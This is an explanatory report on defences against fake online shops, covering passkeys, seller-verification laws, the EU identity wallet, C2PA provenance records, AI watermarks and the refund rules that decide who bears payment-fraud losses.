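Browsers would block fewer honest new shops if those shops could prove they were legitimate, but no single proof exists. A shopper may want to know whether a site belongs to the company it names, who is behind that company, and whether a product photograph came from a camera. These checks require different tools, and passing one is no evidence that a shop would pass the others. For example, a fake store under an invented name isn't copying anyone's site, and it can use real photographs.

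### Passkeys and cloned sites

A passkey lets a shopper log in without a password, and it won't work on a cloned site even if the shopper notices nothing wrong. It uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key can sign a message, and the public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

When a shopper sets up a passkey at paypal.com, their phone creates a new pair of keys. It stores the private key together with that address and sends the public key to PayPal. Each later login then works like this:

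1. PayPal's server sends the browser a random number.
2. The browser looks for a passkey stored for the address it has actually reached.
3. The shopper unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. The phone signs the random number together with the address.
5. PayPal uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the number and the address are right.

On a copy of PayPal's login page at any other address, the process stops at the second step because the phone has no passkey for that address. The fraudster could fetch a random number from the real PayPal and pass it on, much as cloned checkouts pass on one-time codes, but the browser won't use PayPal's passkey on someone else's site. Even if it did, the phone would sign the wrong address and PayPal would reject the login. This protection doesn't depend on users checking the web address, which people rarely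 do closely.

An account with a passkey is only as secure as the other ways of logging in to it. Many sites still accept a password or a texted code from someone who has lost their phone, so a scammer can clone the login page, claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable, and ask for the password or code instead. Passkeys also don't protect card numbers, which a clone of a clothing shop can collect at checkout without requiring a login.

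Passkeys don't protect shoppers from a fake store that operates at its own web address. Such a store could offer passkeys itself, and they would work as designed, confirming at each visit only that the customer had returned to the same site.

### Checking who the seller is

Browsers used to display some companies' names beside the padlock. To qualify, a company had to buy a certificate from a firm that checked that the company legally existed. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc., unrelated to the payment company Stripe. He obtained a genuine certificate for it, and browsers displayed the name. The company and certificate cost $177 in total. Chrome moved these names out of the address bar in 2019. Company names aren't unique, as Deanna Newman of C'est la vie found out, so a shopper may also need an address or a registration number.

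Marketplaces must now collect such details from sellers under the American INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, and Article 30 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied since February 2024.

| | INFORM Consumers Act | Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers covered | Those with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue within a year | All businesses, from their first sale |
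| When the marketplace must ask | Within 10 days of the seller reaching the threshold | Before the seller can trade |
| What it collects | Bank details, tax number, contact details, and an identity document or business record | Payment account, contact details, identity document or electronic identification, and any trade register entry |
| What buyers can see | Name, address and contact details of sellers with at least $20,000 in yearly revenue | Name, address, contact details and any register entry |
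| Main exceptions | Used goods; sellers working from home can hide their street address | Marketplaces with fewer than 50 staff and up to €10 million in turnover; private sellers |

The American threshold leaves room for fraud. A seller of $80 coats can make 199 sales, worth $15,920, before the Act requires any check. The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's details and another ten to verify them. At 20 coats a day, the seller would take a further $32,000 in those 20 days. Marketplaces can check earlier and hold back a new seller's money, but the Act doesn't require either.

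Article 30 closes that gap only for businesses, so a fraudster can avoid it by claiming to be a private seller. The marketplace also only has to make its "best efforts" to assess whether a business's details are reliable. It can compare them with free official databases or ask for supporting documents, but document checks miss many forgeries, as the American government test showed. A fraudster may also pay someone with a real passport to open the account.

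A verified name helps a cheated buyer or the police start tracing the seller, and a marketplace can recognise a banned seller who returns with the same bank account. Enforcement has been modest so far. In September 2025 Temu agreed to pay $2 million in the first case under the INFORM Consumers Act. The complaint was mostly about how Temu displayed sellers' details and took reports of suspicious listings, so the case doesn't show whether seller checks prevent fraud.

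Neither law covers a shop that sells its own goods on its own website, because there is no marketplace to check the seller. European law requires such a shop to publish its name and address, but nobody has to verify them before it opens. The companies best placed to check are those every independent shop depends on, such as its domain registrar, its payment company and the platform that carries its ads. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires registries and registrars to verify the details of people who register domains, but they can do this by confirming only that an email address works, without checking an identity document.

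Stricter checks also harm some honest sellers. Article 30 has no exception for people who work from home, so a jeweller who does has to show strangers their home address. That could be frightening for someone in Newman's position, because the impostor's angry customers could turn up at the door.

Verification also costs more relative to sales when the seller is small. Suppose a check takes $20 worth of the seller's and marketplace's time. That is 0.1% of revenue for a seller with $20,000 in yearly sales, but 10% for someone who sells $200 worth of knitted hats a year. Exempting sellers below a sales threshold would spare the hat knitter, but it would also let fraudsters sell up to that threshold without a check. If lawmakers lower the threshold, fraudsters can sell less before being checked, but more small sellers have to go through the check.

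### The European identity wallet

A marketplace that accepts photographs of passports has to judge whether each picture is genuine. The European Union plans to replace the picture with signed data. Its digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds documents such as an identity card or a driving licence, each digitally signed by the authority that issued it. The user chooses which details to share, and the company receiving them checks the signature. A forger can't produce that signature, so OnlyFake's pictures would fail the check however convincing they looked. Article 30 already lets marketplaces accept electronic identification instead of a copy of a document.

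Every EU country was supposed to offer a digital identity wallet by December 24, 2026. A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) says almost none will meet that deadline and expects the launch in the first half of 2027. The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that in early 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency said no country had deployed or certified a wallet.

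Other counts are slightly higher. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) found in September that three of the 27 countries had delivered a wallet. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by a company that sells wallet technology, also listed three in production in late October. The counts probably differ because of what each source counts as a wallet. For instance, the tracker lists Denmark's app as live but not yet able to do everything an EU wallet should.

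Germany plans to launch its EUDI wallet with around 40 partners on January 2, nine days after the deadline, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026). Estonia, known for its digital government, did not invite bids for its wallet until May 2026. Its Information System Authority (RIA) says in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that signing a contract could take about a year.

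From the end of 2027, very large online platforms and some private companies in fields such as banking and telecommunications will have to accept the wallet. An independent coat shop won't have to, but if it wants to use the wallet, it must register, apply for a certificate and connect its software, which is a lot of work for a shop with one employee.

Using the wallet is voluntary. This protects people who don't own a smartphone or don't trust the app, but it also limits how much the wallet can reduce fraud. If a marketplace accepts either a wallet or a photographed passport, fraudsters will send photographs. The marketplace could restrict sellers who don't use the wallet, for example by paying them only after delivery, but that would disadvantage people who can't use one.

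The wallet could also create a new opportunity for phishing, since a fake store could ask shoppers for their identity data. EU rules require companies to register in advance what data they will request. epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, objects that the certificates the app would need to detect excessive requests are optional. A company could register in a country that doesn't issue them and then ask users across the EU for any data it wanted.

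In April the European Commission (2026) replied that the protection comes directly from the law, which requires companies to keep to what they registered with or without those certificates. epicenter.works (2026) responded by quoting the EU's data protection supervisor, who said that checking a request would be "considerably more difficult and cumbersome" for users without certificates.

On fraud, the campaigners have the better argument. A fake store won't obey a rule that nobody enforces automatically, even if an honest company might. A warning on the shopper's phone would appear before the data was sent. A separate European Union regulation lets registrars suspend a misleading registration without notice, but someone has to spot it first.

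The group also objected to drafts that put a facial image in every wallet and referred to "hindering" tracking instead of preventing it. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports similar warnings that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. A shopper buying an $80 coat has little reason to accept that risk, because the seller's identity is in doubt, not the shopper's.

### What a provenance record proves

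A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states where the file came from and how it has been edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a record to every photograph, and several AI companies attach one to the images their systems make.

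The record depends on hashes, which are short numbers that software computes from data. Changing a single pixel of a picture gives a completely different hash. When someone photographs a coat, the phone computes a hash of the picture. It also records statements, such as the time and the fact that a camera captured the image, and hashes those too. It then puts all the hashes into a document called a claim and signs it with a private key.

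The signature normally belongs to the company that made the phone or software, not to the person using it. If the seller later brightens the picture, a compatible editing program signs a new record that includes the old one, so a viewer can follow the picture's history.

A viewing program checks the record by recomputing the picture's hash and comparing it with the one in the claim. It does the same for the statements, then verifies the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers. If everything matches, nobody has changed the picture since the company's device or software signed it.

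A device can still sign something false. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a validly signed picture based on an image the camera hadn't taken. The hashes and signatures had worked correctly. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

Records also get lost because many platforms shrink pictures on upload and discard the attached data, and a screenshot doesn't copy the record. Viewers can't tell the resulting picture from one that never had a record, so a missing record is not evidence of fraud. C2PA allows companies to keep a copy of the record in a database and find it again from a watermark in the picture, but this only works if the viewer's software checks the database.

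### How watermarks differ

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID marks an AI-generated image by changing its pixels too slightly for people to see. A matching detector looks for the pattern of changes across the whole picture and estimates how likely it is that the watermark is there. Because the pattern is spread out, part of it can survive cropping or compression.

| | Provenance record | Watermark |
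|---|---|---|
| Location | Data attached to the picture | The pixels, sound or words |
| Typical content | Device or software, time, edits, signer | Which company's AI made the content |
| After resizing or a screenshot | Broken or lost | Often still detectable |
| Who can check it | Anyone with compatible software | Anyone with access to the matching detector |
| Result | The record matches or it doesn't | A probability, with some false alarms |

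SynthID's text version watermarks writing by influencing the choice of words. A language model often has several suitable next words, and a secret key makes it slightly favour some of them. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri and colleagues (2024) tested this on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found that users noticed no loss of quality.

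Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key marks half of all possible words as favoured. Human writing would then contain about 50% favoured words, while the model is adjusted to use 70%. A detector that flags any 30-word review with at least 24 favoured words would wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 human reviews, but it would catch only about 16% of the AI-written ones. With 300 words and the same rate of false alarms, it would catch nearly all of them. Real product reviews average about 30 words, so text watermarks will probably do little to identify AI-written reviews, even if nobody edits them.

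### What survives an upload

Platforms have often failed to tell viewers where content came from. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see the note. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that several platforms had labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made posts it had put on them.

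Watermarks survive handling better, although this depends on the design. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested three image watermarks against ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping, and against deliberate attempts at removal. StegaStamp held up clearly better than the other two. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked seven schemes and left none with a detection rate above 43%. A watermark that survives an ordinary upload may therefore not survive a fraudster's attempt to remove it. All of these tests are at least a year old, and the platforms and watermarks may have improved since.

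A fraudster can avoid watermarks by using an open model that never adds them. Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence that AI made a picture, but not finding one is only weak evidence that AI didn't.

The number of companies using compatible marks matters because shoppers won't try a dozen detectors on one product photograph. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) says Google has been partnering with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others.

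### How people read the labels

Labels can make people distrust true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. People believed a headline less if it was labelled "AI-generated", whether or not it was true and whether or not AI had written it. Labelling a headline false reduced belief about three times as much. Many participants assumed the "AI-generated" label meant AI had written the whole story without human help.

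Provenance records can also make people distrust honest content. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people social media posts with and without provenance information. The information helped them doubt deceptive pictures, but an incomplete or invalid record also led them to doubt honest ones. An honest shop whose editing software breaks the record could therefore look less trustworthy than a shop that never had one.

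Neither study tested shopping. The label might matter less on a shop page, since shoppers know that sellers retouch their pictures, or more, since they're about to pay. PPC Land reports that Meta has argued that too many different labels could risk "overwhelming people". The worry is reasonable, though Meta has an interest in the matter because it would have to display many of the labels.

### A genuine photograph of somebody else's coat

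A signed photograph can carry reliable information about how and when it was taken, but this doesn't show that the seller owns the item pictured. A fraudster could photograph a coat in a department store, using a phone that signs its pictures, and post the photograph on a fake store. A shopper who checked the photograph would find a matching hash, a valid signature from the phone maker, and an accurate record that a camera took the picture last Tuesday.

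The fraudster could also copy a signed photograph from an honest shop, because the hash ties the record to the picture and not to the web page. If the honest shop added its verified name to the record, a shopper who checks the record may notice that the name doesn't match the fake shop.

A marketplace could ask a seller to photograph a coat next to a code that it issued that day. A signed picture would be decent evidence that the seller had access to the coat, but the seller might have borrowed it or might sell the same coat to 100 people.

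Signed photographs are probably more useful in refund disputes, where the buyer has the product and the question is whether the damage is real. A valid record showing no edits would rule out the simplest method of fraud, in which the buyer uses AI to add a crack to an ordinary photograph. It wouldn't rule out photographing a doctored picture on a screen or deliberately breaking the product. Sellers also couldn't fairly require signed photographs while many honest buyers have phones that don't produce them.

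### The law on labelling AI content

The European Union's AI Act now requires AI-generated content to be marked. Article 50 of the act took effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July, gave AI systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, a deadline that has just passed. The separate duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot weren't delayed and have applied since August.

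Makers of AI systems must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. They must also provide a way to detect the mark, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published on July 20. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains.

Much of a fake store falls outside this duty. The guidelines exclude computer code, so a language model can write all of the site's code without marking it. They also exclude very short outputs such as image captions and button labels. Product descriptions and reviews are covered, but attached data is lost when someone copies the text into another page, and a watermark is hard to detect in 30 words.

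A voluntary code on the transparency of AI-generated content describes how companies can comply with the law. It calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Using several layers helps because a watermark may survive when a platform strips the metadata. By November 18 the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or xAI. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law.

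Businesses that use AI have their own duty to label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers objects and places as well as people. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines' examples include an advertisement with an AI-generated product image that could mislead people about the real product, so honest shops will have to take care with their pictures. The owner of a fake store is already committing fraud and is unlikely to worry about a missing label. In practice, the marks that AI companies add automatically therefore matter more against fraud than the labels sellers are supposed to add.

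Labelling and disclosure rules differ elsewhere. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms must check uploads for the metadata. South Korea's AI law has required labels since January 2026, with a grace period before any fines. A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose AI-made performers, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The New York law would cover a video advertisement featuring an invented cap maker, but authorities could enforce it only if they could find the advertiser.

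California has gone furthest in addressing the loss of provenance data. Under a law passed in 2025, large platforms must, from January 2027, show users any provenance data they detect in a file, and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, camera and phone makers must offer buyers the option of signed pictures. The platform rule would help with advertisements that lead shoppers to a fake store, but it wouldn't cover the store's own website, where the fraudster decides which data to keep.

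## Payment controls and who bears the loss

When a shopper pays a fake store despite all these checks, their chance of getting the money back depends mostly on how they paid. If three people each send the coat shop $80, one by card, one by bank transfer and one in cryptocurrency, different companies can stop or reverse each payment.

### Cards and chargebacks

When a shopper buys an $80 coat by card, the checkout sends the payment to the shop's payment company, called the acquirer. The acquirer passes it through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which can refuse it. If the payment goes through and the coat doesn't arrive, the shopper can ask the issuing bank for a chargeback, usually within about 120 days of the promised delivery date. The issuer takes the $80 back from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. The shop can object and offer evidence,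 such as a delivery record, and the network settles the dispute if the issuer and acquirer can't.

If the shop's owner has vanished, the acquirer normally bears the loss, so it has good reason to check new merchants and hold back some of their takings. Suppose the coat shop sells 50 coats a day and complaints start after three weeks. An acquirer that pays out daily would have paid the shop about $84,000 by then, while one that holds each payment for 30 days would have paid it nothing. But an honest new shop would also have to wait 30 days for money it might need sooner to buy stock.

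Chargebacks are simplest when the order never arrives. If a fraudster ships a cheap scarf instead of a coat, there is a delivery record, and the buyer has to show that the shop promised a coat. Some buyers also abuse chargebacks, and may support a false claim with an AI-generated picture of damage.

### Bank transfers and mule accounts

A bank transfer has no equivalent of a chargeback, and in Britain the money usually arrives within seconds, so the best time to stop a transfer is before the money leaves the account.

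Many banks compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. It works well against someone who pretends to collect money for a real firm, because the account will usually be in another name. It is little use against a fake shop with an account in its own trading name, because the names match. The buyer may wrongly take the match as a sign that the shop is honest.

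Banks also use software to look for unusual payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives staff time to talk to a customer who still believes the scammer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) calls this "breaking the spell". Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who insist on paying a scammer.

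After a victim sends money, the receiving bank may still be able to freeze it. Fraudsters often collect money through mules, people who receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on, sometimes unknowingly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes a property deal in Missouri in which an older person received a fake email with instructions to send over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a scam victim, whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised it and alerted the sending bank, which recalled the transfer.

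### Cryptocurrency

No bank or card network can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. But most buyers first send ordinary money to an exchange, a company that sells cryptocurrency. Their bank can question that transfer, although a name check won't flag it because the money is going to the exchange named on the payment. The exchange can refuse to send coins to a cryptocurrency address it knows fraudsters use. Once coins are sent, investigators can follow them on a public ledger, and another exchange may freeze them if they reach one of its accounts.

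Warning victims before they pay again may save more money than trying to recover cryptocurrency they have already sent. The FBI estimates that it saved $226 million in 2025 by contacting 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment scams, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on how much they would otherwise have sent.

### What the FBI managed to freeze

An FBI team set up in 2018 asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.164 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives the losses for transfers within the United States, and subtracting these from the total gives the losses for transfers abroad.

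| Transfers | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833m | $507m | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331m | $172m | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164m | $679m | 58% |

The 58% figure reveals little about ordinary purchases. The average incident involved about $298,000, and the team handled only one for every 260 complaints to the FBI's centre. Most of its cases used to be business email compromise, though it saw more tech support scams and account takeovers in 2025. It also acts only on cases that meet its criteria, which for transfers abroad have traditionally included a minimum of $50,000 and a report within 72 hours. A shopper waiting for a coat may not suspect fraud for two weeks, long after that 72-hour limit has passed.

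The 58% is also a share of the money, so one $6 million transfer counts as much as 75,000 purchases of an $80 coat. Cases with victims aged 60 or over were smaller, averaging about $102,000, and banks froze only half of the money in them. Freezing money doesn't guarantee that the victim gets it back.

British figures are probably closer to what most victims can expect. According to Frontier Economics, sending banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund, and they recovered nothing in 72% of claims.

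### The British refund rule

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split each refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim, and the customer normally gets the money within five business days. The regulator planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of qualifying claims.

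The rule excludes card payments, transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and claims made more than 13 months after the payment. A bank can also refuse a claim from a customer who was very careless, unless a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to resist the scam.

Other limits can easily prevent shoppers from recovering their money. A bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so the buyer of an $80 coat (about £60) could get nothing back. Small losses are typical. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that purchase scams under £200 were the most common cases in a survey by the regulator. The rule also excludes "civil disputes" over the quality or delivery of goods, so someone who paid a fictitious craftsman by bank transfer and received a poor-quality cap might have trouble claiming.

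In the first 18 months, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics counted excluded payments as well and found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. According to UK Finance, victims of purchase scams got back 78% of their losses in 2025, up from about 62% in 2024.

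How much victims get back still depends on their bank. Before the rule, the highest and lowest refund rates among the 14 largest banking groups were 61 percentage points apart, according to Payment Expert (2026). Across the firms that Frontier Economics studied, refunds after the rule ranged from 21% to 94% of losses, although differences in record-keeping explain part of that range. The regulator plans a December 2026 consultation on changes, according to its policy roadmap.

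### Other countries' rules

In June 2026, Britain was still the only country that required refunds for authorised payment fraud, Seers reported for Reuters. Other countries cover fewer victims or make refunds depend on what a company did wrong.

The European Union's Payment Services Regulation isn't law yet. National governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation would require banks to check the payee's name on every transfer. Subject to conditions, they would also have to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, within 15 business days. Someone who authorizes a payment to a fake coat shop wouldn't have a general right to a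 refund.

The deal that EU negotiators reached in November 2025 also makes online platforms liable to banks if they leave up fraudulent content after a warning. The EU's current case against Meta over scam advertisements could end in a fine, but a fine wouldn't refund any shoppers.

The new rules would start in mid-2028 at the earliest. In *Impact of PSD3* (2026), Clifford Chance expected most of them to apply after 21 months and those on payee checks after 27. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* later reported 18 to 21 months from publication. Meanwhile, customers of payment firms in Ireland bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

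Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, lets the government require banks, telecom companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Victims can seek compensation from companies that fail to do so. These duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it, and at the end of 2025 the government was still consulting on the designations.

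Singapore's rules, in force since December 2024, cover phishing that leads to unauthorised payments. The bank bears the loss if it failed to carry out specified duties, such as sending payment alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company failed to block scam texts properly, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

American federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card payments to $50 and lets credit card customers dispute charges for goods that never arrive. If a thief uses a stolen password to send money from someone's bank account, the bank must usually refund it, as long as the customer reports it promptly. But the bank generally owes nothing if a convincing phone call persuades the customer to send the money. Fraudsters who use AI to persuade people to make payments themselves may therefore shift the loss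 from banks to victims. Shopping agents could make it harder to tell whether a customer authorised a payment, because a signed permission makes the payment look authorised.

| | Buyer who sends a transfer to a fake shop | Companies covered besides payment firms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Refund up to £85,000, less up to £100 | None | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union | No general right to a refund | Platforms that ignore warnings | Final vote due December 14, 2026 |
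| Australia | Compensation if a company failed in its duties | Telecom companies and platforms | Passed in February 2025; duties start after designation |
| Singapore | Not covered | Telecom companies | In force since December 2024 |
| United States | No general federal right to a refund | None | Long-standing law |

### The FTC's rule against impostors

Since April 2024, an FTC rule has banned people from posing as a business or a government body. Under the rule, the FTC can sue offenders in federal court to recover victims' money and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Recovering money had become harder in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the law the FTC had mostly relied on didn't allow it.

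In the rule's first year, the FTC brought five cases and got 13 websites shut down for impersonating the agency. Several cases involved firms that falsely claimed government ties while selling student debt relief. Five cases are very few for a type of fraud that costs Americans billions of dollars a year.

The rule would cover a website that clones a real coat brand, but not a shop that claims to be run by an invented craftsman. It helps victims only if the FTC can find the fraudster and some of the money. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a caller who clones a relative's voice.

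### What happened when banks had to pay

The main argument for making banks liable is that liability gives them a reason to prevent fraud, which they can often do more easily than their customers. A student's bank, for example, can see that dozens of strangers are sending money to the student's account, while a shopper can't. Before October 2024, that bank usually lost nothing when the account received stolen money. Suppose mule accounts at one bank receive £10 million a year in refundable scam payments, and a £1 million system would stop half of them. Under the old rules, the system would have saved the bank almost nothing in refunds, but it now saves £2.5 million because the receiving bank pays half of each refund.

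The regulator hired Frontier Economics to assess the rule, and the findings fit this argument. Losses to scams over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. One firm that hadn't signed up to the earlier voluntary refund code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls.

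This is decent evidence that the rule had some effect, but it doesn't establish how much. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period often move back towards the average anyway. The rule also covered the whole industry at once, so there were no unaffected firms for comparison.

The fall seems to conflict with UK Finance's figures, in which losses rose by 19% in 2025. According to Frontier Economics, UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier uses the payment date. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so many of those UK Finance counted in 2025 probably began before the rule took effect.

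That explanation works less well for purchase scams, because a buyer usually notices within weeks that an order hasn't arrived. UK Finance recorded 37% higher losses from purchase scams in 2025 than in 2023. Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments rose in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams involving goods and services. The rule may well have reduced larger frauds, but there is little sign that it has reduced fraud by fake shops.

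Some critics expected refunds to make customers careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but they told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use. Low awareness may matter more, because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and it can't make people careless if they don't know about it. Customers could still become careless as more of them learn about the rule, although refunded victims in the regulator's survey said they felt more vigilant.

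Confirmed false claims are rare, at 0.5% of claims by value, though a few firms suspect more than they can prove. Honest customers have faced more delays and questions, mainly on riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of Faster Payments has kept growing, but banks could have delayed many honest customers' payments without it showing in the total. Frontier Economics couldn't estimate the cost of this inconvenience.

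The effect on prices is probably small so far. Total refunds stayed about the same because fraud fell as the refund rate rose. Banks and other payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. If they passed all of it on, each British adult would pay about £1 more a year. The cost was much heavier for some firms, including one whose refund costs rose by 2.6% of its revenue.

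Subtracting those costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, the range that the Payment Systems Regulator quotes in its announcement. But fraudsters may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on scam transfers abroad rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics calculates that if the rule caused the whole rise in transfers abroad, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after allowing for scams that victims hadn't yet reported. It still thinks the rule was worthwhile because fraud would probably have grown without it, partly because of AI. That is plausible, but Frontier Economics didn't measure AI's effect.

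Banks also object that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. UK Finance traces 66% of cases and 32% of losses to online sources, and another 17% of cases and 28% of losses to telecommunications. If liability makes banks prevent more fraud, the same reasoning supports making a platform pay when it keeps running a scam advertisement after a warning. It would be harder to prove that the advertisement led to the loss, though. A bank has a record of the payment, but linking it to a particular advertisement often depends on the victim's memory, and UK Finance warns that victims don't always know where a scam began.
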